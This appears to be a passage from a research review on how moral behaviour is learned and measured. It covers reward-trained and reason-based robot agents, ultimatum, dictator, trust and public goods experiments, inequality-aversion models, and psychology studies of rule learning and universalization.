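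*Pedagogical Games* provides better evidence that moral training can carry over. It reports that training a model on games made up only of numbers reduced its harmful actions by up to 35 per cent in unrelated interactive settings. Recalling textbook answers about the prisoner's dilemma is unlikely to have that effect. But the benefit appeared only after training on repeated public goods games that suited the model's ability, and not after two-player games of reciprocity like those Gemma had played.

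### Good conduct for the wrong reason

A model that cooperated in every new game, however the experimenter worded it, might still not be cooperating for the reason that makes cooperation right. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) gives the example of someone who can buy a plane ticket or donate the money to Doctors Without Borders. The charity receives the same amount whether the person donates because people are dying or because most doctors have brown eyes, but only in the first case does the person act for the right reason.

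An agent that learns from a reward will pursue whatever is rewarded. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss a toy problem from 2016 called Cake or Death, in which an agent doesn't know whether it ought to bake a cake for three people or kill them. Baking earns 1 if baking is right, and killing earns 3 if killing is right. The agent can also ask which is right before acting, and its best policy is to ask and then do what it is told. The problem's designers considered this policy sensible, which it is if the aim is to collect rewards. But they also called the reward "ethical", and by that standard killing three people is the right thing to do half the time.

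Knoks and Slavkovik also think a single number is a poor substitute for reasons, because reasons come in different kinds. If you break a promise to have dinner with a friend in order to save a drowning child, you owe your friend an apology because the promise still counted for something. A reward of 9 could mean 10 for saving the child minus 1 for breaking the promise, or 9 for something else, and the agent learns the same thing either way. They prefer systems that give separate rewards for separate moral considerations, but they object to a fixed ranking of those considerations, since a promise can matter more than someone's welfare on one occasion and less on another. The same objection applies to MoralityGym's ranked norms.

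### An agent with explicit reasons

When nobody can tell why a trained agent acts as it does, one remedy is to build in its reasons where people can see them. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) proposed such a design, and Dargasz (2025) built a working version in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*.

A simulated robot delivers packages across a narrow bridge. People sometimes stand on the bridge, where the robot may knock them off, and sometimes fall into the water, where they will drown unless it pulls them out. The robot starts with no moral rules. When it goes past a drowning person, a "moral judge" tells it that it had a reason to stop, and it adds a rule that it should rescue anyone in the water. It learns in the same way not to push anyone off the bridge, and which of the two duties comes first when it can't fulfil both. One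 neural network handles deliveries, another handles rescues, and a third blocks moves that are likely to push someone in. The robot's rules determine which network is in control.

The judge in the experiments was a program that put rescue first. Dargasz compared this robot with one that learned everything from a single reward combining deliveries, rescues and pushes. In that reward, moral results needed a weight of 0.53 relative to deliveries if the robot always started from the same place, but 3.56 if it could start anywhere, because a robot one step from finishing its delivery needs a strong incentive to turn back. The table shows the results of 1,000 runs of each test.

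| Test | Robot | People rescued | People pushed | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Same setting as in training** | Reasons | 631 of 631 | 44 | 1,000 |
| | Reward only | 874 of 874 | 0 | 1,000 |
| **People fall in at a new place** | Reasons | 99 of 396 | 0 | 1,000 |
| | Reward only | 61 of 791 | 7 | 1,000 |
| **Someone stands on the other bridge** | Reasons | – | 438 | 1,000 |
| | Reward only | – | 195 | 477 |

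The robot without explicit reasons behaved better in the setting it had trained in. It waited briefly for the bridge to clear and still reached the drowning person in time. It also learned where people would fall in and went there beforehand, whereas the reason-based robot had often finished its delivery before anyone needed help. The reason-based robot pushed someone in each of the 44 runs where its duties conflicted, because it ranked rescue first and could not recognise that a short wait would satisfy both duties.

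Both robots performed badly when Dargasz changed the setting. The reason-based robot headed for the spot where people used to fall in. When someone stood on the bridge it normally used, it knocked them off in 438 runs, although it had a correct rule against doing so. The network meant to block such moves had not been trained with anyone on that bridge. Dargasz could identify this cause because the design separates the robot's reasoning from its skills. He could also keep the rules and retrain only the blocking network and then the delivery network. Until the delivery network was retrained, the robot kept trying to take a route it could no longer use. The other robot needed a new reward and complete retraining. On a larger map with three bridges, the calculation of that reward had not finished after two hours.

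The reason-based robot acts on its reasons in the sense that, without the rule about drowning people, it carries on with its delivery. But the simulation signals when someone is in the water, and the judge specifies that this matters and how much, so the robot never has to detect or weigh anything itself.

The fixed ranking led to the worst results when Dargasz introduced chance. Each of these runs began with the two duties in conflict, and a collision had a 50 per cent chance of pushing someone in. When a person in the water had a 10 per cent chance of drowning at each step, the robot completed 761 rescues in 1,000 runs and pushed people in 456 times. At 30 per cent, it completed 413 rescues and pushed people in 450 times. Dargasz defends the ranking by arguing that the judge did not know these odds. A judge who learned them would have good reason to reconsider, but could only reverse the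 ranking, because the robot's rules cover whether someone is in the water but not how likely the robot is to reach them in time.

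## Laboratory games with human players

Human players bring their own motives to a game, whereas a programmer chooses an artificial agent's reward. Experimenters have to infer those motives from what the players do, so economists pay players real money that depends on their choices. They usually also keep the players anonymous and let each pair meet only once, so that players don't act to protect their reputation or avoid revenge.

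### What people do with the money

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide it as proposed, and if she refuses, neither gets anything. A selfish responder would accept any amount above zero, so a selfish proposer would offer almost nothing. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen pooled 75 results from 37 papers in a meta-analysis. Proposers offered 40 per cent of the money on average, and responders rejected 16 per cent of offers.

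A proposer who fears rejection may offer 40 per cent for purely selfish reasons. The dictator game removes that fear, because the other player has to accept whatever the first player, the dictator, leaves. Engel (2011) pooled 25 years of experiments in *Dictator games* and found that 64 per cent of dictators gave something and that the average gift was 28.3 per cent of the money.

In *Trust games*, Johnson and Mislin (2011) collected 162 versions of the trust game, in which one player sends money to a second, who may return some of what he receives. More than 23,000 people took part, and the first players sent half of their money on average. The share varies widely between studies. In *The determinants of trust*, representative samples in six rich countries sent 60 per cent and returned 34 per cent of what they had available. In *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments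 using mobile platforms*, players sent 29 per cent in one experiment and 38 per cent in another.

Some of the money sent in a trust game is a gift. *Trust Games and Beyond* (Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, 2019) describes an experiment in which James Cox had some players send money that the experimenter tripled but the receiver could not return. They sent $3.63 on average, compared with $5.97 in the ordinary game. Cox also tested the distinction that Conitzer and his co-authors draw between betraying someone and declining to make a gift. Receivers gave the other player $4.94 on average when that player had chosen to send them money, and $2.06 when similar sums had come from the experimenter. So people do repay trust, but they would have given about two fifths of the apparent repayment anyway.

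The public goods game has more players. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) reports a version played by 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages, in anonymous groups of five. In each of ten rounds, every player received 12 lempiras and chose how many to put into a shared pool, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally among the group. A player got back 0.4 lempiras for each one she contributed, so contributing always cost her money, but if everyone contributed everything, each ended the round with 24 lempiras instead of 12. Across 27 earlier studies of such games, players contributed an average of 37.7 per cent of their money, according to *Aging and wisdom*.

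Contributions usually fall when people play repeatedly. *Empirically testing a relationship between cooperation and the prime numbers* analyses data from people who played a series of 27 one-off games. The average contribution fell from 6.53 tokens in the first game to 1.64 in the ninth and 1.07 in the last, when 21 per cent of players still contributed.

### How far behaviour varies

Most of the early players were students in rich countries. When Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies around 2000, average offers ranged from 26 per cent among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58 per cent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. *Social preferences across different populations* reports that people with more exposure to markets made higher offers in both the dictator and ultimatum games. This counts against the view that trade makes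 people selfish, though it may only mean that people who are used to trading have rules for dealing with strangers.

Modern societies differ much less. *Cross-Cultural Variation in Cooperation* (Spadaro, Graf and colleagues, 2022) pooled 1,506 studies of social dilemmas from 70 societies. After adjusting for differences in how researchers ran the games, it found very little variation between societies, and none of the expected factors, such as religion, the rule of law or collectivist values, explained it. Some differences remain in other games. Johnson and Mislin found that people sent less in trust games in Africa than in North America, and Oosterbeek and colleagues found regional differences among responders but not among proposers.

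Groups within one country can differ too. The Honduran groups diverged onto lasting paths of low or high cooperation, much as one would expect in a repeated game with several equilibria. (The experimenters did not tell them how many rounds there would be.)

### A dislike of being behind

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the best-known explanation of these results in 1999. They assumed that people care about their own money and dislike inequality, especially when they are the ones with less. For two players, with x for a player's own money and y for the other's, her payoff is

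U = x − α max(y − x, 0) − β max(x − y, 0).

The expression max(y − x, 0) is the amount by which she is behind, or zero if she isn't behind, and α is the weight she gives it. Similarly, β is the weight she gives to the amount by which she is ahead. Fehr and Schmidt loosely called α envy and β guilt, and assumed that α is at least as large as β.

Suppose a responder with an α of 1 gets an offer of $3 out of $10. Accepting would give her $3 and leave her $4 behind, which is worth 3 − 4 = −1. Refusing is worth 0, so she refuses. An offer of $4 would leave her only $2 behind and be worth 2, so she would accept it. In general, accepting a share s of the money is worth s − α(1 − 2s), which is at least zero when

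s ≥ α/(1 + 2α).

With an α of 1, she rejects any offer below one third. Fehr and Schmidt chose the following distribution to match earlier ultimatum experiments.

| Weight on being behind (α) | Share of people | Rejects offers below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | – |
| 0.5 | 30% | 25% |
| 1 | 30% | 33% |
| 4 | 10% | 44% |

Seventy per cent of responders would therefore reject an offer of 20 per cent, and in real experiments most responders do reject offers that low. But this agreement does not test the theory, because Fehr and Schmidt chose the weights to fit such results.

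A fairer test is whether the same weights predict behaviour in a different game. For β, Fehr and Schmidt assumed 0 for 30 per cent of people, 0.25 for another 30 per cent and 0.6 for the rest. A dictator who gives away $1 loses $1 and reduces her lead by $2, so she gives only if 2β is more than 1, in which case she gives until both players have the same amount. The table compares the pooled results with the model's predictions, which assume that proposers know how many responders have each weight.

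| | Fehr and Schmidt's weights | Pooled experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Average ultimatum offer | 43% | 40% |
| Ultimatum offers rejected | 3% | 16% |
| Dictators who give something | 40% | 64% |
| Average dictator gift | 20% | 28% |

The model predicts the averages fairly well for such a simple formula. Real proposers can't know exactly whom they face, which may account for many of the extra rejections. The model is less accurate for individual dictators, because it predicts that each will give half or nothing, and many people give something in between. A formula in which dislike of a gap grows faster than the gap itself would allow for this, but it would have more parameters to estimate.

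The formula also helps explain why public contributions decline. In the Honduran game, a player who holds back one lempira gains 0.6 and moves one lempira ahead of everybody else. If the other four contribute everything, she will too only if her β is at least 0.6. With Fehr and Schmidt's weights, all five members meet that condition in about 1 per cent of groups. One selfish member is enough to stop the others contributing, because they would fall behind him if they did. The model therefore predicts that in a single round the pool will be empty in nearly every group. It is less able to explain why a fifth of players were still contributing after 26 games.

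Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) tested the model on individuals by having the same people play four games, including the ultimatum game and a public goods game. Inequality aversion predicted the behaviour of the whole group fairly well, but it predicted less accurately what a person would do in one game from what she had done in another. If α and β were stable traits, predicting individual behaviour should have been the easier way to confirm the theory, because it didn't require guessing how α and β were distributed across people.

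*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) pooled 289 estimates of the two weights from 40 articles. The mean was 0.467 for being behind and 0.331 for being ahead, which would make the average responder reject offers below 24 per cent. But 57 of the 145 estimates for being behind were zero or negative, and people who disliked being behind were no more likely than others to dislike being ahead. Being behind also mattered more in games where another player made choices than in tasks where one person decided alone.

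That last finding suggests that some of what is counted as envy in the formula is anger at what the other player did. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) tested this. A proposer could offer a split of 8 for himself and 2 for the responder, or one alternative. When the alternative was an equal split, 44 per cent of responders rejected the 8–2 offer. When the proposer had no real choice, 18 per cent rejected it, and when his only alternative was to keep all 10, 9 per cent did. Responders to the 8–2 offer were always choosing between 2 and nothing, so a theory based only on final amounts predicts the same rejection rate in each case.

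### Giving, taking and the names of games

In the taking game, the recipient starts with the money and the dictator decides how much to take. The possible outcomes are the same as in the dictator game, so inequality aversion predicts the same division. Flage (2024), in *Taking games*, pooled 39 experiments and found that recipients ended up with 35.5 per cent of the money in the taking game and 27.5 per cent in the dictator game. Individual studies had found differences in both directions, and the pooled difference is fairly small. It was larger when players had earned the money beforehand or when the recipient was a charity.

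At least three explanations are possible. People may hate losing money more than they like gaining it, so giving away $5 of their own hurts more than not taking $5 from someone else. They may stick with whatever division they start from. Or they may think taking is worse than not giving. Flage describes an experiment by Korenok, Millner and Razzolini that favours the third, moral explanation. Most dictators chose to play a giving game over a taking game with identical payoffs, and would give up much of their money to avoid taking. Conitzer and his co-authors wanted game trees to represent much the same distinction.

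Adding a chance to take can also make people less generous. John List (2007) let dictators give part of $5 to another player, and 71 per cent gave something. When List added the option of taking $1 from the other player, only 35 per cent gave anything, 20 per cent took the dollar, and 45 per cent neither gave nor took. Some of this last group would evidently have given money if taking had been impossible. Someone who cares only about final amounts, and prefers giving $1 to giving nothing, should still prefer it when taking becomes possible. But someone who wants to avoid the meanest option can reasonably change her mind, because giving nothing is no longer the meanest option. Engel's meta-analysis reported no significant effect from the option to take, but Zhang and Ortmann (2014) re-analysed the same data and found that the option significantly reduced giving.

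The names used in a game also affect how people play it. In a study by Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004), about two thirds of players cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma called the Community Game, and about one third did when the same game was called the Wall Street Game. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi report that players trusted more when the instructions called the others "partners" instead of "opponents". In another experiment, Maasai players sent and returned less when the researcher called the trust game an *osotua* game. The word refers to a lasting bond in which people ask for help only when they need it and others give it freely. The players probably gave less because they took the name to mean that nobody was in need, rather than because they trusted each other less.

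Inequality aversion can explain some of these results. A player with a β of at least 1/3 cooperates in the standard prisoner's dilemma if she expects her partner to cooperate, and a friendly name may raise that expectation without changing her preferences. This explanation doesn't work for the taking game, because the other player makes no decision.

### Paying to punish

In many public goods games, players can pay to reduce one another's earnings after seeing who contributed what. In *Justine Effect*, average contributions fell from 10.98 to 2.98 Czech crowns over six rounds without this punishment, but rose from 11.06 to 12.38 with it. In the 40-round game in *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, punishment kept contributions rising, while public disapproval raised them only temporarily.

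*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) points out that higher contributions don't necessarily leave a group better off, because a fine costs both the person who pays it and the person who imposes it. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same game in 16 cities and found that players in some of them, including Athens and Muscat, often punished not only free riders but also people who had contributed more than the punishers themselves.

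A victim who punishes may want revenge, so Fehr and Fischbacher (2004) gave the power to punish to an unaffected observer. A dictator with 100 points could give some to a recipient who had none. The observer had 50 points and could take 3 from the dictator for each point spent. Almost two thirds of observers punished dictators who gave less than half, and they punished more heavily when the dictator gave less.

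Inequality aversion can explain part of this punishment, though people often cite it as proof that punishers care about norms and not just outcomes. With three players, Fehr and Schmidt's formula averages a player's gaps with the other two. If the dictator gives nothing, an observer who pays 1 point narrows the dictator's lead over her by 2 and her own lead over the recipient by 1. That is worth α + β/2 to her, so she punishes if this sum is more than 1. With Fehr and Schmidt's weights, at most 40 per cent of observers meet that condition. The rest of the punishment needs another explanation, such as a belief that the dictator has broken a rule.

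### Bicchieri's two expectations

According to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people follow a social norm only if they have both an empirical expectation that enough other people follow it and a normative expectation that enough of them expect others to follow it too. How many is enough varies from person to person. If enough people have both expectations, a social dilemma becomes a coordination problem, in which each is willing to cooperate as long as the others are.

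This fits several of the results. A new name for a game may tell players which norm applies. In a survey of public goods experiments, Chaudhuri reports that many players are conditional cooperators, who contribute more when they believe others will. If such players aim to give slightly less than the average, or if a few selfish players keep lowering it, contributions will fall round after round without anyone becoming less moral.

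The two expectations usually agree, since people mostly do what they think others ought to do. Bicchieri and Erte Xiao (2009) separated them in a dictator game by telling dictators what earlier players had done, what those players thought one should do, or both. Each piece of information favoured either sharing or selfishness. In some versions the two conflicted, as they do in a city where everyone condemns littering but litters anyway. In those versions, what dictators expected others to do predicted their choices, while what they expected others to approve of had no significant effect once the researchers controlled for the first expectation.

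The result supports half of the theory by showing that people may abandon a norm they know others endorse if they think others are breaking it. But under the theory both expectations are necessary, so approval should have mattered too, at least among dictators who expected others to share. Approval does seem to matter to children. ASU Now's *Choose the generous reward* (2019) describes a study in several societies in which children, starting at about eight to ten years old, shared more when told that the generous option was "right" and less when told that the selfish one was. The children may have wanted to please the adult who told them, or may have taken "right" to mean "what people here do".

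### Estimating the weight of "what if everyone did this?"

Homo moralis, who gives weight κ to what would happen if everyone acted as she does, often makes the same choices as someone who dislikes inequality. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, for example, either type may cooperate if she expects her partner to.

The two types can behave differently when they expect their partner to defect. Someone who dislikes inequality then gets 1 by defecting, while cooperating would give her 0 and her partner 3, so she defects however much weight she gives to inequality. Homo moralis still cooperates if her κ is high enough. Researchers who know what players expect can therefore tell the two types apart.

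A study by Ingela Alger and Boris van Leeuwen (2021), cited by Nunnari and Pozzi, added κ to Fehr and Schmidt's formula and estimated all three weights together from choices in several kinds of social dilemma. Individuals varied a great deal, but two types described the players well. Both cared about what would happen if everyone did the same, but one also disliked inequality, while the other was spiteful and wanted others to have less. The spiteful type is evidence that moral motives don't always occur together, because such a player has a scruple about her own conduct but no goodwill towards the person who benefits from it.

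Miettinen, Kosfeld, Fehr and Weibull (2020) compared six models, including inequality aversion and homo moralis, in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moved first. They asked players to predict what others would do and used the answers in fitting the models. The best models explained about 80 per cent of the choices. That is a good fit to a single game, but Blanco and her co-authors' results are a reason to doubt that the same weights would fit another game.

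### Small sums and strangers

In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a responder who refuses $3 out of $10 also refuses $3,000 out of $10,000. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that responders reject less often when there is more money to divide. Andersen and colleagues (2011) tested much larger sums, up to 20,000 rupees, in villages in north-east India, and rejections of low offers fell almost to zero. People may still resent an unfair offer of that size, but few will give up thousands of rupees to show their resentment.

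Researchers keep players anonymous to isolate moral motives, but players know that a researcher will see the results. Winking and Mizer (2013) avoided this problem by giving casino chips to people at bus stops in Las Vegas and mentioning that they could share them with a stranger nearby. These people did not know they were in an experiment, and none of them shared. This doesn't show that gifts in ordinary dictator games are insincere, because being asked to divide money may make people think about fairness while a windfall may not, and almost nobody shares windfalls with strangers in daily life.

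Even in a well-controlled game, the same act can have several possible motives. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi describe a study in which only 36 per cent of those who sent money in a trust game expected to get back more than they had sent. In another, players could keep $5 or risk it for a 46 per cent chance of $10. Only 28.6 per cent took the risk when it was a lottery, but 54.3 per cent took it when the outcome depended on whether a stranger would repay them. They may have felt that showing distrust would be insulting, or they may not have wanted to keep the $5 because that would leave the stranger with nothing. In a third study, by contrast, people demanded better odds to trust a person than to accept a bet. The amount sent in a trust game is therefore a poor measure of trust, and surveys don't resolve the ambiguity. In some studies, people who said that most people can be trusted sent no more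 than others did, but they returned more.

Several researchers have compared the same people's conduct inside and outside the laboratory. Benz and Meier (2008) compared students' donations in an experiment with their donations to university funds, and found correlations between 0.25 and 0.4. (A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 means a perfect one.) The experimental donations closely resembled the ordinary ones, and other studies have usually found a weaker link. When Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2019) reviewed the literature, only about 40 per cent of the reported correlations were statistically significant, and the average was 0.14, so play accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in conduct. In their own experiment, people's play in games was a poor predictor of whether they would help or donate outside them.

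Romano, Spadaro and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Trust Across Societies During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, found no consistent relation between how much a society's people cooperated with or trusted strangers and how the society fared in the pandemic. A second dataset of 112,136 people gave the same result. They suggest that managing a pandemic may not be much like a public goods game, in which case these results would be weak evidence about cooperation in general.

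Games seem to predict behaviour best when they resemble a problem the players already share. Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010) studied 49 groups in Ethiopia that manage forests in common. Each member gains by cutting more wood, but all lose if everyone does. Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators in a public goods game had healthier forests, and their members spent more time patrolling for rule-breakers.

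## Experiments on how people learn and apply moral rules

A game can show whether people keep to a rule about cutting wood, but not how they learned what the rule covers or how they would judge someone who broke it. To study learning and judgment, psychologists describe a case, ask people whether the action in it was wrong, and compare their answers with a formal model's predictions.

### Learning a rule from a few examples

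Suppose a father says "No!" when his daughter puts a toy on the stairs. His "No!" fits both a narrow rule against putting toys there and a broad one that also forbids walking past a toy someone else has dropped. Parents rarely spell out what a rule covers, yet people tend to infer the narrow kind, which forbids doing something but not allowing it to happen.

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), explained this with the size principle, which also helps to explain how children learn words. Suppose a rule h covers size(h) kinds of case, and each kind is equally likely to come up as an example. Any particular series of n examples then has a probability of

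(1/size(h))ⁿ.

If the broad rule covers twice as many cases as the narrow one, an example that fits both is half as probable under the broad rule. Three such examples favour the narrow rule by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1. A girl who began with no preference should now be about 89 per cent sure of the narrow rule. If she had first thought the broad rule four times as likely, she should still favour the narrow one by 2 to 1.

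*Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) illustrates the size principle with a friend who picks a die with between 6 and 10 sides and rolls it 12 times without getting more than 5. A ten-sided die could produce those rolls, but they are about 459 times as probable with a six-sided die. The sample-size bounds of learning theory treat two rules that fit all the examples as equally good, whereas the size principle also considers the examples that never came up.

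Nichols and his co-authors taught people new rules by showing them violations. According to *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the work, people who saw examples of someone causing an outcome extended the rule to other acts and other outcomes, but not to someone who failed to prevent the outcome. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, report that a single example was enough. The size principle can't easily explain this result by itself, because one example favours a rule over one twice its size by only 2 to 1.

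Ayars and Nichols suggest that people have also learned, more generally, that most rules are about acts. In their first study, some participants learned three rules against producing an outcome and others learned three rules against allowing one. The second group was more likely to think that a new rule also forbade allowing an outcome. In the second study, three such rules had a stronger effect than one. In the third, people who had read about laws that punish accidents were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents.

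Experience can change people's expectation that rules are about acts, so experience may have created it. But these studies don't refute the rival view that the distinction is innate, because someone born with that expectation might also change her mind after three rules in a row that weren't about acts.

The size principle also assumes that the examples are a fair sample of everything the rule forbids. But a father notices a girl who puts a toy on the stairs more readily than one who walks past a toy already there. If he would have commented only on acts whichever rule he had in mind, three examples of acts favour neither rule, and the 8 to 1 ratio no longer holds. May's separate concern is that many everyday wrongs are failures to act, such as unpaid debts, unanswered emails and forgotten birthdays. Nichols can reply that people see examples of those too and widen the rule accordingly, though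 a full theory would have to show how.

### Whom does a rule cover?

According to one anthropologist, the Mbuti of central Africa thought it wrong to steal from each other but fine to steal from villagers. Psychologists have often explained rules like this by a built-in tendency to assume that every group has its own rules. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested whether the size principle could explain such rules instead.

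In one study, 480 adults saw an island inhabited by two cartoon peoples, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About 35 per cent of each group wore a ribbon. A video then showed four ribbon-wearers from one group, each labelled "against the rule". Participants had to decide whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was also breaking the rule. If the rule applied to everybody, it would be a strange coincidence for all four offenders to come from a small minority, so the size principle favours a rule for the minority alone. If people assumed that each group has its own rules, the size of the group would not affect their answers.

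The table shows how often people extended the rule to the other group, and how often a learner would do so if she followed the size principle and had no initial preference. In the last row, the island had only one group, and the question was about an outsider.

| Offenders' share of the island | Unbiased learner | Adults | Children aged 5 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | – |
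| 80% | 29% | 48% | 55% |
| 100% | 50% | 71% | – |

Adults took the size of the group into account. Among the 120 children, those aged seven and eight behaved much like adults, while the younger ones mostly applied the rule to everyone. When the offenders came from the small minority, 38 per cent of the older children's answers extended the rule to the other group, compared with 66 per cent of the younger children's.

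People extended the rule far more often than the unbiased learner, and Partington and colleagues conclude that they start with a preference for rules that cover everyone. The adults' figures fit that explanation poorly. If the percentages reflect how confident a typical person was, the first row implies that this person initially thought a rule for everyone about 240 times as likely as a rule for one group, while the third row implies only about twice as likely. A learner with no initial preference, who counted the four examples together as 0.6 of one example, would extend the rule 28, 40 and 47 per cent of the time in the first three rows. Those figures are very close to the adults', although this account doesn't explain the 71 per cent in the last row. Adults may just have doubted that four cartoon figures in a video were much evidence, rather than being especially inclusive.

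People can acquire a narrow morality without any tribal instinct if they see only narrow examples. Their inference from those examples would be reasonable, but the resulting rule might still be unjust.

### Learning how much other people count

Much of morality concerns how to weigh one person's interests against another's, which a list of forbidden acts doesn't settle. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, each player has fixed weights of this kind. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) proposed a model of how a child might acquire such weights.

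In their model, a person's utility includes the utilities of other people, each multiplied by a weight. The definition is recursive, so if Ana gives Ben's utility a weight of 0.5, and Ben gives Cara's a weight of 0.5, then Ana indirectly gives Cara's a weight of 0.25, even if Ana and Cara have never met. The weights depend on general principles about, for example, relatives, members of one's own group and people at large.

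A child can infer from what adults do how much weight they give to other people's welfare. Suppose her mother gives up something worth 3 to her so that a cousin can have something worth 5 to him. The mother must weight the cousin's welfare at least 3/5 as much as her own. If she refuses the same sacrifice for a stranger, her weight for strangers must be lower. Real behaviour is less consistent, so the model uses probabilities, but the principle is the same. A child who assumes that the weight applies to cousins in general can predict how her mother will treat a cousin neither of them has met, which she could not do if she merely copied what her mother did.

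A child can know her mother's values without sharing them. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that learners set their own weights both by moving towards the values of people they care about and by adjusting their principles to match their feelings about particular individuals. The first process alone would only spread and average a society's existing values. The second can produce new ones, because someone who grows fond of one outsider may come to give more weight to outsiders in general.

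This fits a case that May thinks is difficult for Nichols to explain. American attitudes to gay people changed within a few decades among old and young alike, so new parental teaching can't have been the main cause. May thinks a larger factor was that people already loved children, friends and colleagues who later came out. But a person whose moral principle conflicts with her affection for a friend can also treat him as an exception or think less of him. The model's assumption that she will revise the principle instead is the part that most needs evidence. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues explored it with simulations, not participants.

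### When the act itself feels wrong

In 2013 the psychologists Cushman and Crockett independently proposed that some moral intuitions come from the kind of learning that makes a rat press a lever. In *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, Greene (2017) explains the theory and largely accepts it.

A model-based learner chooses an act by using its knowledge of cause and effect to predict the results. A model-free learner assigns each act a value based directly on how well it has turned out before. The Q-learning agents that played the prisoner's dilemma were model-free, and some rats apparently are too. In one kind of experiment, a hungry rat is trained to press a lever for food, then allowed to eat until it wants no more. Under some conditions, it starts pressing again when it is put back by the lever, apparently because pressing has kept its learned value even though the rat no longer wants the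 food.

Suppose a child is scolded or sees the other child cry each time she pushes someone, and count each experience as a reward of −10. If her estimate of the value of pushing starts at zero and each experience moves it a tenth of the way towards −10, it is about −6.5 after ten pushes. As an adult on the footbridge, she still feels bad about pushing, even though this push would save five people. She has no such history with railway switches. If she reasons from consequences, she reaches the same conclusion in both cases, but she has to overcome a strong feeling against the act only on the footbridge.

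This would explain why people in many cultures judge the two trolley cases differently, though few can say why. Pushing people hurts them everywhere, so people can learn the distinction without being taught it. Greene once suspected an innate aversion to this kind of violence, but he now thinks learning matters more.

Nichols objects that hardly anyone learns that incest is wrong by trying it, and that parents tell children the rules in words. May replies that being told not to lie leaves out the exceptions, and that children may discover these by noticing that white lies rarely hurt anyone or get anyone punished. The reward account seems most convincing for things that small children actually do, such as hitting and pushing. People must learn the rules they have never broken mostly in some other way.

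### What if everyone felt free to do it?

People also judge acts for which they have neither a rule nor a bad feeling. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) uses an invented case of this kind. John is one of 20 holidaymakers who fish in a lake. A new hook catches many more fish. If fewer than three people use it, no harm follows, but if more than seven do, the fish will die out by the end of the summer. John learns from the others that none of them will use the hook. In one version this is because none of them wants to, while in the other all 19 would like to but don't because they are worried about the fish.

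John's hook does no harm in either version. Yet 76 per cent of participants found it acceptable for him to use it when nobody else was interested, and only 44 per cent when everybody was. Levine and colleagues think many participants were asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same, which they call universalization. Let U(0) be how well things go if nobody uses the hook, and U(n) how well they go if all n interested people do. The probability that someone judges the act acceptable is then

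1 / (1 + exp(τ[U(0) − U(n)] + β)),

where τ is the influence of the difference on the verdict and β is a general leaning towards one answer.

The words "felt free" explain why it isn't wrong to be a dentist, even though society would collapse if everyone became one. Most people wouldn't become dentists even if everyone felt free to. The participants' reasoning also differs here from that of homo moralis, who asks what she would get if everyone acted as she does. With 20 hooks in the lake, the fish die out whether or not the other 19 people had wanted one, so she would reach the same answer in both versions.

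Levine and colleagues compared universalization with four other accounts. In a second experiment, all the neighbours were interested in the hook but committed to traditional fishing, and the researchers varied only whether widespread use would endanger the fish. The table shows each account's prediction of how this would change the perceived acceptability of John's act.

| What people might ask | If 19 others are interested, not none | If the hook can't endanger the fish |
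|---|---|---|
| What if everyone felt free to? | Less acceptable | More acceptable |
| What will John's hook do? | No change | No change |
| What will it add if everyone interested uses one? | No change | No change |
| Is there a rule against it? | No change | No change |
| Do the others seem to think it wrong? | Less acceptable | No change |
| **Participants' approval** | **From 76% to 44%** | **From 51% to 93%** |

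(The third account predicts disapproval only when the number of interested people is near the danger zone. With 19 others the fish are doomed anyway, so one more hook adds nothing.)

In another version, John runs a tour boat and wants to use a new engine oil. If too many people use it, the fish will die, but his own business won't suffer. Approval still fell from 71 per cent to 42 per cent when the fishermen were interested in the oil too. A Kantian test of whether John's plan would defeat itself can't explain this, since his plan would still work if everyone copied it. People evidently considered everyone who used the lake.

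Alternatively, participants may have feared that John would tempt the others. His act would then be riskier when the others were interested, but this risk wouldn't matter if the fish were safe. Levine and colleagues excluded people who didn't accept that the others would abstain, though they excluded 394 of the first 1,000 participants based on this and other control questions. The remaining participants may still have judged out of a habit of caution learned where people do copy each other.

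A study with children partly addresses this worry. Children aged 4 to 11 heard a story about Jimmy, who wants to take a stone from a path for his collection when nobody is around to see him. They were less likely to approve if all the other children in the story wanted a stone too, but the effect was small. Of the roughly 180 who heard both versions, 79 per cent gave the same answer each time, 26 children changed their answer in the expected direction, and 11 changed in the opposite direction.

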